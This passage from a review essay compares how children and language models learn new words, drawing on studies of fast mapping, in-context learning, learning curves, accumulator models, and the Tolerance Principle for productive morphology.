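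Children's first color words are similarly hard to learn. Carey and Bartlett cite a 1978 dissertation by Mabel Rice, who worked with 11 children about the same age as theirs who knew no color words. Rice needed an average of 85 trials to teach them to say "red" when she pointed to a red object and asked its color, and 52 more to teach them "green". She then tried to teach them to tell the two apart. Four children still could not after 1,000 trials over several weeks, and the others needed 430 on average.

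Among Carey and Bartlett's subjects, by contrast, children who could name nine or more colors learned no more about "chromium" than children who could name four or fewer. Two of those who learned something could name at most one color when the study began. The tasks differed, because Rice's children had to give the right word reliably, while most of Carey and Bartlett's learned only part of a meaning. Still, the difference between the two studies is so large that the number of exposures a child needs must depend heavily on what the child already knows, and knowing a single color word may make the next one much easier to learn.

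## What language models learn about a word from one exposure

A language model can meet a new word in its prompt, which is the text a user gives it, or in its training text. If the sentence "Grandpa sharpened the tolver before he cut the hedge" appears in the prompt, the model can often use the invented word "tolver" at once, but it keeps nothing when the conversation ends. Researchers call this use of the prompt in-context learning. If the sentence appears in the training text, the model learns by changing its weights. This in-weights learning can last, but a single example usually changes the weights too little for the model to use the word.

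### One sentence in the prompt

Suppose the prompt is that sentence followed by "You use a tolver to". A transformer deals with it roughly like this:

1. It splits "tolver" into pieces from its vocabulary, perhaps "tol" and "ver", and represents each piece of the text by a list of numbers, its embedding.
2. Layer by layer, it updates the numbers at each position with information from earlier positions, an operation known as attention. By the end of the first sentence, the numbers reflect that somebody sharpened something and then cut a hedge.
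3. At the second "tolver", attention picks out the first one and the words around it, and brings that information forward.
4. The model gives a high probability to continuations such as "cut" or "trim".

No weight changes along the way. A user who asks about tolvers in a new conversation gets a guess based on the spelling.

Some of this learning is copying. Transformers develop components called induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current word piece and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If "tolver" has already appeared in the text, an induction head favors "ver" after "He put away the tol". Copying alone lets the model reproduce the word but not work out what it means.

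### One sentence in the training text

If the same sentence turns up during training, something quite different happens (the probabilities here are invented):

1. The training program puts the sentence in a batch with about 2,000 other passages.
2. After "Grandpa sharpened the", the network gives "tol" a probability of 1/100,000, a surprisal of 16.6 bits.
3. The program adjusts the weights to lower the surprisal over the whole batch. The probability of "tol" rises to 1/50,000, which is still tiny.
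4. The following batches contain no tolvers. They push the weights in other directions, and much of the gain disappears.

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) tracked how OLMo, an open language model, learns and forgets new facts. The researchers resumed training from saved copies with 1 or 7 billion weights and added passages about invented things, such as a government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, 100 steps apart, in either identical or varied wording. Each exposure raised the probability the model gave to the invented details, and the probability then fell until the next exposure. The first exposure raised it the most. Forgetting was fast at first and then slowed, with each doubling of the time since the last exposure removing about the same share of the gain.

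The larger model gained more from each exposure, but a model that had read nine times as much text gained no more per exposure than it had earlier in training. Children, however, need fewer exposures per word as they get older, according to *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*.

Chang and colleagues suggest that a model learns a fact only if it recurs before the gain in probability from its last appearance has worn off. If the gaps are longer, the probability never builds up, however long training lasts. Vlach and Sandhofer give a similar explanation for why children keep useful words and lose the rest.

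One example can still have a measurable effect. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted texts into the training data of models with 1 or 8 billion weights, randomly assigning each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. On three sets of test questions, a single copy of a question made the models more likely to answer it correctly. The same number of copies had a weaker effect when the models trained on five times as much other text. The final model had forgotten texts inserted only during the first quarter of training. Both studies tested memory for passages and facts, so they give only indirect evidence about learning a new word's meaning.

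### Training a model to learn words

A model's ability to use a word from the prompt comes from its earlier training. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, trained models specifically for it, with a method they call Minnow:

1. Pick a fairly rare word from the training text, such as "ski", and take five sentences that contain it.
2. Replace the word with a placeholder symbol, which is the same for every word.
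3. Train the model to predict the five sentences in a row, piece by piece.
4. Repeat with another word.

The placeholder means "ski" in one episode and something else in the next, so storing a meaning for it in the weights doesn't help. The models can predict the later sentences in an episode well only by working out the placeholder's meaning from the earlier ones. Between episodes, the models also trained on ordinary sentences.

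Wang and colleagues used two small collections of text, each about as much language as a child hears in a year. CHILDES had 5.8 million words and punctuation marks and 7,790 words to practice on. The other collection, a mix of children's books, conversation and encyclopedia articles, had 7.8 million words and punctuation marks and 15,821 words to practice on.

The main test used words that did not appear in the models' training data. A model saw four sentences for each of four new words, then had to choose which of the four belonged in a further sentence, with the word replaced by a placeholder. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The models got 72% right on words from CHILDES and 77% on words from the mixed collection. Llama-3 8B, a much larger model trained on far more text, got 71% and 78%. So a small model can match a large one on this task if it has had enough practice. But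 a model can sometimes choose the right word by topic alone. If three of the words come from sentences about cooking, farming and music, and the fourth from sentences about snow, a model can match a sentence about mountains to the fourth word.

Two other tests come closer to learning from a single exposure. In one, each of two new words appeared in one sentence, such as "A dax needs two people" for a noun. The model then had to decide which of them belonged in an unrelated sentence, so it could not rely on topic. Llama-3 got 64% right before Minnow training and 83% after, where guessing would give 50%. The training adjusted only the embeddings of the placeholder and of the symbol between sentences, so most of the ability was probably already in the network.

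In the other test, the model defined a word after seeing it in one sentence. Given a sentence about a collector who sighed that an antique watch was a "swiz", the trained model wrote "a thing that is not genuine or authentic". The dictionary sense is a deception or trick, so the model's definition captured the fakeness but not the intent to deceive. "Swiz" is a real word that may have appeared in Llama-3's original training data. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem with the small models by keeping the test words out of their training text.

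### What the training text has to be like

Ordinary language models acquire in-context learning without such exercises. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, traced this to how words are distributed in language. Most words are rare, but a rare word tends to come in bursts. "Ibex" is missing from most books but may appear twenty times in a chapter on mountain animals, so seeing it on one page is a good reason to expect it on the next.

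The researchers tested the idea with pictures of handwritten characters in place of words. Each training sequence had eight characters with their labels, then a ninth character for the model to label. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character had already appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could either look back for its label or remember it from earlier training. To see which it did, they first tested it on new characters with arbitrary labels, where it had to look back. They also tested it on familiar characters whose labels were nowhere in the sequence, so it had to rely on memory from training.

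When sequences were burstier, the models relied more on looking up labels in the context and less on remembering them. Increasing the number of different characters from 100 to 1,600, which made each one rarer, had the same effect. When all characters were equally common, the models looked labels up but did not store them. When a few characters made up most of the data, the models stored the labels of the common ones and stopped looking labels up. They did both well only when frequencies fell between these extremes and followed Zipf's law, as they roughly do in real languages. Even then, they never memorized the rare characters. This suggests that models memorize the meanings of common words, and that exposure to rare words trains them to look for meanings in the context.

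In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) studied when induction heads form, using web text and artificial text generated from tables of word-to-word probabilities. They found that their formation depends on how often a word recurs within the stretch of text the model processes and, more strongly, on how reliably the same word follows it again. The heads form when 10% of words are recurrences and the same word follows 90% of the time, but not when 90% are recurrences and the same word follows 10% of the time, although both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs.

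In these experiments, a Zipfian distribution made a difference only in borderline cases. This does not necessarily contradict Chan and colleagues, who argued that Zipf's law mattered because it let a model both look up answers in the prompt and remember answers from training. Induction heads also explain only part of how models learn from examples in the prompt, and some researchers attribute this learning mainly to other components.

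The balance can also shift with further training. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) studied an artificial task that a model could solve with either strategy. In-context learning appeared and later gave way to a mixture of the two, although they shared parts of the network and helped each other to form. Large language models evidently keep both abilities.

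### Expecting names to go with shapes

After learning that balls are round and cups are cup-shaped, children expect the next object name to refer to things that share a shape too. Psychologists call this the shape bias. It is an example of an overhypothesis, a generalization about generalizations. In a 2002 study by Linda Smith and colleagues, 17-month-olds who spent eight weeks learning names for categories based on shape then applied the name of a new object to other objects of the same shape.

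Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, tested whether small language models, with 3.4 to 25.6 million weights, form this expectation from artificial text. The text contained sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". Blickets were always "mundi", which stood for a shape, while the words for their color and texture varied. Each of the 32 nouns was paired in this way with one of ten shape words, so some nouns shared a shape.

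In all 120 training runs, models given a trained noun and two shape words always preferred the right one. For nouns they had never seen, they were right 50 to 52% of the time, which is chance. But the test with new nouns is hard to interpret because it gave the models no examples of them. Even a child with a strong shape bias could not say what shape a "zull" is without seeing one.

A smaller, fairer test put the sentence "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing" before the question, and the average rank of the right shape word improved from 5.65 to 4.28. But the rank improved almost as much, to 4.33, when the question was about a different new noun. The models had become more likely to predict "sallo" in that kind of sentence, whichever noun was in it.

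The pattern was present in the text, since a statistical model built to look for overhypotheses detected it there. The network failed partly because training had never adjusted the embeddings of the new nouns, so it represented all of them almost identically and could hardly learn anything about "zull" in particular. Minnow avoids this by training one placeholder on thousands of words. The text was also unlike real language, with 32 nouns that recurred in a few fixed sentence patterns, and Chan and colleagues' results suggest that such text favors memorizing over looking back. Cacioli acknowledges that richer text might lead to a different outcome. The study is good evidence that memorizing examples does not automatically produce the expectation, but weak evidence about larger models trained on natural language.

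Models trained on large numbers of images and captions seem to treat shape as important. In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave invented names to 90 pictured objects, some familiar, some entirely new, and some hybrids, such as a cross between a boar and a toaster. They then altered each picture in up to 20 steps, for example by removing parts, bending the shape or changing the texture. They tested five models, including GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, none of which was among the strongest of 2026.

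After one labeled picture in the prompt, the models used a new name like "blomwich" most readily for new objects and least readily for familiar ones like chairs. Children also resist second names for things they can already name.

Thirty adults and the five models then rated, from 1 to 7, whether the original and the altered picture could share the name. Missing or added parts and changes of shape lowered both groups' ratings most, while changes of color or background lowered them less. But the models accepted the name after much larger changes. Halfway through the steps for removing parts or bending the shape, people's average rating was below 3, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6. Some of this gap comes from the models' tendency to agree. When the researchers showed one of the models pairs of completely different objects, it gave a rating of 6 in 30% of cases. Which changes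 lowered the ratings most is therefore better evidence of a shape bias than the ratings themselves.

### Is learning from the prompt like fast mapping?

A language model can sometimes make a sensible guess at a new word's meaning from one use in its prompt, as a child can from hearing it once. Unlike a child's fast mapping, learning from the prompt leaves no lasting memory of the word. A child usually has a scene in view, while a text-only model has just the sentence, but both can use grammar to tell whether the word names a thing or an action.

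Children and models differ most in retention. Two-year-olds often lose a new name within five minutes, but some children remember one for weeks. A model can use the exact sentence while it is in the prompt, but retains nothing of it afterwards. Chan and colleagues compare the prompt to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that quickly stores recent experiences, and the weights to the neocortex, which learns slowly. The comparison fits the speed of each, but unlike the prompt, the hippocampus can keep a memory after a conversation ends. One way for a model to keep a word is to add it to the vocabulary and train only its embedding, as in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025). That still takes a round of training for each word.

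Models also generalize differently from facts in the prompt than from facts they were trained on. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in the prompt or through further training. One set described fictional celebrities, always giving the name before the description. When asked to pick the name that went with a description, the model was nearly perfect with the facts in the prompt and nearly always wrong after training on them. The gap was smaller for other material. In the test closest to hearing one sentence about a new word, the only fact given about an invented category was which larger category it belonged to, and the model did poorly either way.

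A model can also store a fact in its weights but fail to retrieve it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of a small model on invented capitals, always in the form "The capital of X is Y". Both could complete that sentence almost every time. Given "Capital of X:" as an item in a list, one copy was never right and the other was right 97.7% of the time. The successful copy had earlier been trained on different facts in five wordings, none of them exactly this one. Giving the other copy four times as much training on the original sentences did not help. A model that fails a test on a new word may therefore still have stored something about it, just as a child may know more about "chromium" than one question reveals.

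Earlier learning matters for children as well. A toddler can work out "whisk" by elimination only after learning "cup" and "ball". But Jang and colleagues found that practice helped models even when it paired countries with the wrong capitals, so what carried over was partly a way of answering rather than knowledge of the world. The small models of Wang and colleagues needed thousands of practice words before they could learn a new one from a few sentences. The nursery school children who learned something about the single word "chromium" had not spent the previous year practicing how to learn color names.

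## How many exposures a word needs, in children and in models

Even learners who need only one informative exposure to a word will tend to learn common words first, as the propose-but-verify account implies. A frequency effect is therefore not evidence that learning is gradual, and it leaves open how many informative exposures a word takes.

### Waiting for an informative exposure

Suppose a child hears a word f times a month and a share p of those exposures is informative, perhaps because the child happens to be looking at the right thing. Informative exposures then come at an average rate of p × f a month, so a child who needs only one waits 1/(pf) months on average. If one exposure in 100 is informative (p = 0.01), the average wait is 1 month for a word heard 100 times a month and 10 months for a word heard 10 times a month. The child learns the more common word nine months earlier on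 average, although one informative exposure is enough to learn either word.

The spread of ages at which children learn a word is more revealing than the average age. If one informative exposure is enough, luck matters a great deal, and some children will learn the word years before others. If children need many, good and bad luck largely cancel out, and most children learn the word at a similar age. Mollica and Piantadosi (2017), in *How Data Drive Early Word Learning*, used this difference to estimate how many informative exposures a word takes. They illustrate the idea with three imaginary cases, in each of which children learn a word at 24 months on average:

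| Informative exposures needed | How often they come | Age at which the child starts counting | Standard deviation of the age of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Once a month | Birth | 4.9 months |
| 4 | Every six months | Birth | 12 months |
| 12 | Once a month | 12 months | 3.5 months |

If children learned a word from a single informative exposure, and such exposures came every 24 months on average, the age at which they learned it would have a standard deviation of 24 months. About one child in seven would still not know the word at four.

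Mollica and Piantadosi fitted curves of this kind to CDI reports in 13 languages. They estimated that a typical word takes about ten informative exposures to learn, and that these come about once every two months. Children seem to start accumulating evidence at about two months of age for understanding words, and somewhat later for saying them. In most languages, curves fitted to only the first half of the data for each word predicted the full curve better than two standard alternatives did.

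These estimates imply that most hearings of a word teach children very little. A word that makes up one in every 5,000 words of a child's input occurs about 100 times a month, so one informative exposure every two months is about one hearing in 200. More frequent words did not have many more informative exposures. For words that children say, the correlation between log frequency and the rate of informative exposures was 0.32, and for words that children understand there was no reliable correlation. Mollica and Piantadosi suggest that for a word like "tiger", a whole visit to the zoo might count as one informative exposure.

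The researchers inferred these exposures from the shape of the curves rather than observing them, assuming that children are alike and that a child's rate of learning stays constant once it starts. They report that their conclusions hold even if children differ. But if children get better at learning words as they grow, the ages at which they learn a given word will bunch together, and the analysis will overestimate how many exposures the word needs.

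### Buckets, drops and the vocabulary spurt

Accumulator models describe learning from repeated exposures more generally. In *Toward a "Standard Model" of Early Language Learning*, Kachergis, Marchman and Frank (2022) picture each word as a bucket and each exposure as a drop. The child knows the word when the bucket is full. Hard words have big buckets, and frequent words receive more drops. The model also covers words learned from one exposure, if the bucket is so small or the drop so large that one drop fills it. It leaves out forgetting, which would be a leak in the bucket.

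Accumulator models changed how psychologists explain the vocabulary spurt. According to Samuelson and McMurray's *What does it take to learn a word?*, children usually say their first word between 10 and 12 months and then add one or two a week. When they can say about 50 words, typically near 18 months, they start adding words much faster. Psychologists used to attribute this spurt to a change in the child, such as suddenly realizing that things have names.

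McMurray (2007), in *Defusing the Childhood Vocabulary Explosion*, argued that the spurt would happen without any such change, and that it is inevitable if children learn many words at the same time and only a few of them are easy. McMurray simulated a learner with 10,000 words. Each word gained one point at every time step, and the learner knew the word once it reached a threshold. Most thresholds were close to 4,000 points, and only a few were much lower. The learner acquired 1,481 words in the first 2,600 steps and 3,966 in the next 600, which is more than eleven times as fast. Although every word kept gaining points at the same rate, learning sped up because few words had low thresholds and many had medium ones.

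The result held under several changes to the simulation. Learning sped up whether each known word made the remaining words easier or harder to learn. It also sped up when the difficulty of each word came from the frequencies of 2,000 real English words, and when all words had the same threshold and only one word gained a point at each step, chosen at random with frequent words more likely to be picked.

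A spurt in the number of words a child knows is therefore not evidence that the child has become better at learning them. Samuelson and McMurray point out that children do improve in many relevant ways at about this age, including in following a speaker's gaze and in using words they know to learn others. They argue only that the spurt does not require these improvements.

To find out whether children learn more from each exposure as they get older, researchers need to follow the same children over time and record which words they know. Kachergis, Marchman and Frank fitted accumulator models to single reports on 5,429 English-speaking children and found that the fit improved when age, as well as the amount of input, could affect learning. They also concluded that the data available at the time could not fully test such models.

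### Do children learn more from each exposure as they get older?

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, which the psychologist Michael Frank released in August 2026, uses reports on 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old whose parents had each filled in the checklist at least three times. Repeated reports are needed because a single one cannot show whether a child has always learned efficiently or has recently sped up.

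In Frank's statistical model, the log odds that a child says a word equal the child's ability minus the word's difficulty. Ability grows with age as follows:

> ability = baseline efficiency + κ × log(age ÷ 18 months) + log(waking hours per month)

Baseline efficiency differs from child to child, and the number of waking hours is a constant (365), so all growth comes from the middle term. Because ability is on a log scale, the odds that a child says a word rise in proportion to age raised to the power κ (kappa), the acceleration exponent. If κ is 1, the odds double when age doubles, and a month of input raises them by the same amount at any age. Frank calls this a pure accumulator. If κ is greater than 1, later months raise the odds more.

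Between 18 and 24 months, a child's age increases by a factor of 4/3. In a pure accumulator, the odds of saying a given word rise by the same factor. With an exponent of 10.6, they rise by a factor of (4/3)^10.6, or about 21. A child with a 10% chance of saying "spoon" at 18 months would have a 13% chance at 24 months in the first case and a 70% chance in the second.

Frank's estimates were all far above 1:

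| Data | Children | Acceleration exponent | Standard deviation between children |
|---|---|---|---|
| American English (Thal) | 639 | 11.5 | 3.2 |
| American English (Smith) | 152 | 12.9 | 5.1 |
| American English (Marchman) | 162 | 10.6 | 6.6 |
| Norwegian | 792 | 13.3 | 5.7 |
| Japanese | 96 | 11.6 | 5.5 |

The pure accumulator fitted badly in every language. It could not account for such fast growth in so many words, and it put the ages at which children learn the checklist words between 5 and 254 months (about 21 years), whereas the accelerating version put them between 14 and 35 months. The exponent barely changed when Frank left out the easiest and hardest words or used only a random quarter of the checklist. Children clearly differ in how fast they speed up, but three or four reports per child are too few to measure one child's exponent reliably.

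Frank also estimated how many times children had heard each word by the age at which half of them say it, using the word's frequency in CHILDES and an input of about 561,000 words a month. Within each word class, the later children learned a word, the fewer times they had usually heard it by then. Age of acquisition explained 38% of the variation in the number of exposures for nouns, but only 3 to 13% for verbs, adjectives and function words.

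The checklist may exaggerate this trend because it leaves out words that few toddlers know. It would exclude a rare word that took thousands of exposures to learn, so the rare words it includes tend to need few. This bias does not affect the exponent, because Frank's model estimates each word's difficulty from the reports without using its frequency.

But the exponent also depends on the assumption that, for an unchanging learner, the odds of saying a word rise in direct proportion to the input. The waiting-time account instead assumes that a child learns a word after a fixed number of informative exposures. If a child needs ten, and they arrive at a constant average rate from birth, the odds would rise at first with about the tenth power of age, and still with about the fifth power at the age when half of children know the word. An exponent well above 1 can therefore arise even if the learner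 doesn't improve, though an exponent of 10.6 at the halfway point would require more than forty informative exposures per word. Frank's results are strong evidence that children's learning curves are steep, but weaker evidence that the curves are steep because children get more out of each exposure as they get older.

### Language models on the same scale

To compare children with language models, Frank trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on up to 24 million words from CHILDES, roughly what a child hears by the age of three. Like Chang and Bergen, Frank fitted an S-shaped curve to the surprisal of each checklist word. The steepness of this curve is in the same units as the children's exponent. One set of curves followed models through 20 training passes over the same text. Another compared 180 separate models, each trained to its best performance on between half a million and 24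 million words. This second approach is closer to comparing children of different ages, because the larger training sets contained everything in the smaller ones plus new text.

In both sets, the exponents clustered around 1. The median over 609 words was 1.16, and half of the words had exponents between 0.93 and 1.46. The same curve-fitting method gave medians of 6.3 to 10.2 for the children's data, so the gap does not come from different statistical methods. It also does not depend on GPT-2 or on child-directed speech, since the four models that Chang and Bergen trained on books and Wikipedia had exponents similar to Frank's.

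Frank's second comparison used whole learners instead of single words. A language model's average surprisal has a floor above zero, because nobody can predict every word a speaker will choose, and training can remove only the surprisal above that floor. In Frank's models, each doubling of the training text removed about 20% of what remained above the floor, whether the text grew from half a million words to one million or from 12 million to 24 million. Frank calls this constant proportional returns. The returns still diminish, because each further 20% reduction takes twice as much additional text as the one before.

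Frank calculated a similar quantity for children from the chance that a child says each word on the checklist. The share of the remaining loss that children removed rose with age. Some rise is inevitable as a child nears the end of a fixed list of words, but the measure can never exceed 1 for a pure accumulator, and the children's values were well above 1.

These comparisons still use a yes-or-no measure for children and a graded one for models. A parent either ticks "spoon" or doesn't, while a model's surprisal for "spoon" can fall by tiny amounts. If a child's knowledge of a word grew as smoothly as a model's but the child began to say the word only past some threshold, parents' reports would change more abruptly than the knowledge itself. This could explain some of the gap in steepness. A fairer test would apply a similar threshold to each model or measure children's knowledge in degrees.

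Frank's models also learned only from ordinary training. Frank mentions that a model specially trained to learn new words from its prompt might behave differently.

### Why later exposures might count for more

Frank suggests two main reasons why children's word learning might accelerate. One is maturation, since memory improves over the first three years and children process speech faster. The other is that children get better at learning, because they can use the words and grammar they already know to work out new words, and they better understand what speakers intend. Rowland and colleagues (2026) tested a computational model based on a related idea, in which differences between children's vocabularies come from an interaction between how much they hear and what they already know.

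Changes in the input are a less likely explanation. Recordings from four earlier studies showed no reliable change in the number of words children hear per hour between 8 and 36 months of age. Frank also cites evidence that parents don't closely adjust their language to the child's level, and that giving language models simpler text first does not improve their learning. Richer conversations between parents and older children could still play a part.

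Processing speed is the explanation with the most direct evidence. A child who quickly recognizes "ball" in "Can you put the ball in the crate?" has more time to work out what a crate is. *Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* (Frank, Marchman and colleagues, 2026) combined 26 datasets on 2,555 English-speaking children aged 6 months to 6 years. The children saw two pictures and heard a sentence like "Look at the ball!" while a camera recorded their eyes. Speed was how long a child who was looking at the wrong picture took to switch to the right one.

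Children recognized words faster, more accurately and more consistently as they got older, and the gains were largest early on, as the power law of learning predicts. Among children of the same age, those who recognized words faster tended to have larger vocabularies (a correlation of 0.35). Children who were faster at the start of a study also added words more quickly afterwards.

If faster word recognition caused vocabulary growth to accelerate, the children whose recognition speed improved most should also have gained vocabulary fastest. The study found no such relationship (coefficient 0.00, standard error 0.02). Frank, Marchman and colleagues caution that most children were tested only a few times and that their analysis assumed vocabulary grows in a straight line. The study was observational, so children may recognize words quickly because they know more words, or some general ability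 may underlie both. On present evidence, speed helps to explain why some children learn words faster than others, but not why children in general learn faster as they get older.

The acceleration could also come partly from learning to speak, since Frank analyzed only reports of which words children say. As speaking gets easier, the odds of saying each word on the checklist rise, and this would appear in Frank's model as faster word learning. Frank recommends repeating the analysis with direct tests of children's knowledge. The study also relies on how well a statistical model fits the data, and an experiment that changed what children heard would give better evidence about causes.

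### How much language children and models receive

The acceleration matters, whatever its cause, because children learn from so little language. At 561,000 words a month, a child hears about 20 million words by the age of three, and Frank takes 30 to 40 million as an approximate upper limit. Developers routinely train language models on trillions of words. At the child's rate, a person would need about 150,000 years to hear one trillion.

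Home recordings support the figures for children. Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026), in *The Richness of Experience*, recorded 12 to 14 hours a day in the homes of young children, for a median of 960 days per family. Automatic transcripts of the speech around eight of the children contained 6 to 27 million words per child. Some of that speech was probably not addressed to the child, and in earlier research, speech to other people did little for the youngest children's vocabularies.

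Frank proposes that children's growing efficiency may explain how they learn from so much less data than large language models. This is plausible, but the totals are not directly comparable, because a large language model learns many languages and a great deal of factual knowledge, while a three-year-old learns one or two languages with the help of sight, touch and people who respond. Frank's models trained on 24 million words are a fairer comparison, although they processed their input 20 times and children hear theirs only once.

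Raviv and colleagues found that a neural network can learn at roughly a child's pace from one child's input. Their network started with random weights and no knowledge of words or speech sounds. It received each child's input one day at a time, in the order the child heard it. At the end of each day, it also replayed some speech from earlier days, much as the brain is thought to replay memories during sleep. The network's vocabulary growth closely followed the child's, as measured by monthly checklists, and the daily replay was important for this match.

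This does not contradict Frank's finding, because a vocabulary can grow faster and faster even when the learner gains the same amount from each exposure, as in McMurray's simulation. The comparison is also limited because the network was trained on clean synthetic speech generated from the transcripts instead of the original recordings, and because matching different children required different settings for replay, learning rate and updates per hour. A string of sounds counted as learned once the network could reliably predict it, so "tiger" could enter its vocabulary without any link to tigers.

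## Type frequency and the extension of patterns to new words

A child who needs many exposures to learn "spoon" can then say "spoons" without having heard it. In 1958 the psychologist Jean Berko showed children a drawing of an invented creature, told them it was a "wug", then showed them two and waited for the plural. Children said "wugs", a word they could not have heard before. Researchers still use "wug tests" on children, adults and language models. Linguists call a pattern productive if speakers readily extend it to new words. Whether a pattern becomes productive depends mainly on its type frequency, the number of different words that follow it.

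### Why children say "goed" but not "pled"

English-speaking children hear "said" constantly, but, as Ambridge and colleagues note, knowing it does not lead them to say "pled" for "played" or "obed" for "obeyed". They do extend -ed to irregular verbs, saying "goed" or "holded", which psychologists call over-regularization. Schuler, Yang and Newport, in *Testing the Tolerance Principle* (2016), put the rate of such errors at about 8%, compared with at most 0.2% for errors that follow an irregular pattern, such as "wope" for "wiped".

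Each time a child hears "said", the memory of that form gets stronger, so the child can retrieve it before "sayed" comes to mind. But the child learns nothing about other verbs from hearing "said" again. Hearing "jumped", "kicked" and "barked" once each is evidence about other verbs, because if three unrelated verbs form the past tense in the same way, a fourth probably will too. Kapatsinski (2023), in *Understanding the roles of type and token frequency in usage-based linguistics*, argues that a word should count as a new type only if the learner could not have predicted how it behaves. "Understood" is no extra evidence for someone who knows "stood", because prefixed English verbs form the past tense as their base verbs do.

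Very frequent words may even make a pattern less productive. If people retrieve these words whole, they never use the pattern to produce or understand them. *Historical and psycholinguistic perspectives on morphological productivity* (2025) adds that frequent derived words tend to have more senses and more idiosyncratic meanings, so it predicts that patterns made up mostly of such words will extend less well to rare words. Consistent with this, patterns with many words that occur only once in a corpus tend to be productive. But Kapatsinski cautions that the evidence is correlational and that experiments have yet to establish a causal link.

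The protective effect of token frequency is clearer. Children are less likely to replace "blew" and "feet" with "blowed" and "foots" than to replace the rarer "drank" and "shelves" with "drinked" and "shelfs". Frequency also protects irregular forms over centuries. Kapatsinski cites a study of English in which verbs that were 100 times less frequent became regular ten times as fast.

Frequent forms can also cause errors when a child needs a rarer competing form. English-speaking children say "two mouse" but rarely "two foot", and they use "is" where they need "are" and sometimes say "I are playing". Spanish-speaking children use singular verbs in place of plural ones.

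Early researchers missed many of these effects because they looked at when children first used an ending. The psychologist Roger Brown found no correlation between the frequency of 14 English grammatical elements and the age at which children acquired them. Ambridge and colleagues point out that first use depends on what children want to talk about. Children hear second person singular verbs all the time but rarely say them, because they have little interest in telling people what those people are doing. Frequency effects become clear when researchers instead measure how often children use a form correctly where it is required.

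### A threshold for rules

The linguist Charles Yang argues that a rule does not become productive little by little. In the 2016 book *The Price of Linguistic Productivity*, Yang proposed the Tolerance Principle, according to which learners extend a rule to new words only if it has few enough exceptions. If the rule could apply to N words, the limit is N divided by the natural logarithm of N. With more exceptions than that, learners memorize the words that follow the pattern and extend it no further. Yang, in *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle*, gives these limits:

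| Words the rule could apply to | Exceptions allowed | Share of the words |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40% |
| 20 | 6 | 30% |
| 100 | 21 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 144 | 14.4% |
| 5,000 | 587 | 11.7% |

The formula comes from comparing how long a speaker would take to find a past-tense form with a rule and without one:

1. Without a rule, the speaker stores every verb's past tense in a list, ordered by frequency, and searches from the top. The third most frequent verb takes three steps.
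2. Under Zipf's law, a verb's share of all uses is proportional to 1 divided by its rank. The average search therefore takes N/H steps, where H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to 1/N.
3. With a rule, the list contains only the exceptions, and the speaker checks all of them before applying the rule. If there are e exceptions, every regular verb takes e steps. An exception takes e divided by the sum 1 + 1/2 and so on up to 1/e.
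4. The learner adopts whichever method is faster on average.

For ten verbs, H is 2.93, so the search without a rule takes 10/2.93 = 3.41 steps. With four exceptions, an exception takes 1.92 steps on average and a regular verb takes 4. The average over all ten verbs is then 0.4 × 1.92 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.17, so the rule saves time. With five exceptions, the average rises to 0.5 × 2.19 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.60, so memorizing all ten verbs is faster. The formula N/ln N approximates this break-even point and gives 4.3 for ten verbs.

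In five million words of speech to English-learning children, Yang counted 1,022 verbs in the past tense, of which 127 were irregular. The limit for 1,022 verbs is 147 exceptions, so -ed should be productive. The change from -ing to -ang should not be productive, because only "ring", "sing" and "spring" follow it among the eight verbs ending in -ing in the same speech. The other five ("bring", "fling", "sting", "swing" and "wing") exceed the limit of three exceptions. Accordingly, children asked for the past tense of the invented verb "gling" do not say "glang".

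Schuler, Yang and Newport tested the threshold with a small artificial language, to control exactly what learners heard. Fifteen children aged five to eight learned nine invented nouns from 72 sentences with pictures. In the first version, five nouns formed the plural with "ka" and the other four each had their own marker. In the second, three nouns took "ka" and six were exceptions. The threshold allows at most 4.1 exceptions among nine nouns, so children should form a rule only in the first version.

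The children then had to form the plurals of nouns they had never heard in the plural. They used "ka" 92% of the time after the first version and 17% after the second. Six of seven children in the first group used it every time, compared with one of eight in the second. Twenty adults used it 65% of the time after the first version and 52% after the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. "Ka" was common in both versions because the most frequent nouns took it. Schuler and colleagues suggest that the adults roughly matched how often they had heard "ka", while the children responded to the number of nouns that took it.

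The groups were tiny, and the two versions differed a lot (56% of nouns followed the rule in one and 33% in the other), so children whose willingness to generalize rose steeply but smoothly could have behaved in much the same way. An experiment with 14-month-olds, described in *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (Friedman, Harnad and Shi, 2026), compared mixtures much closer to the threshold. The infants heard 16 sentences, for which the limit is 5.8 exceptions. They extended a word-order rule to new sentences when five of the 16 were exceptions, but not when six were. They also did about as well with five exceptions as with none. That pattern is hard to explain if each additional example makes a rule slightly more productive.

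### What the formula leaves out

Kapatsinski and other critics doubt that people search for words one at a time, because the brain does many things in parallel. Yang replies that such a brain can still work in sequence, as when people recite the digits of pi. Frequency rank also fits adults' recognition speeds for almost 40,000 words better than frequency itself does.

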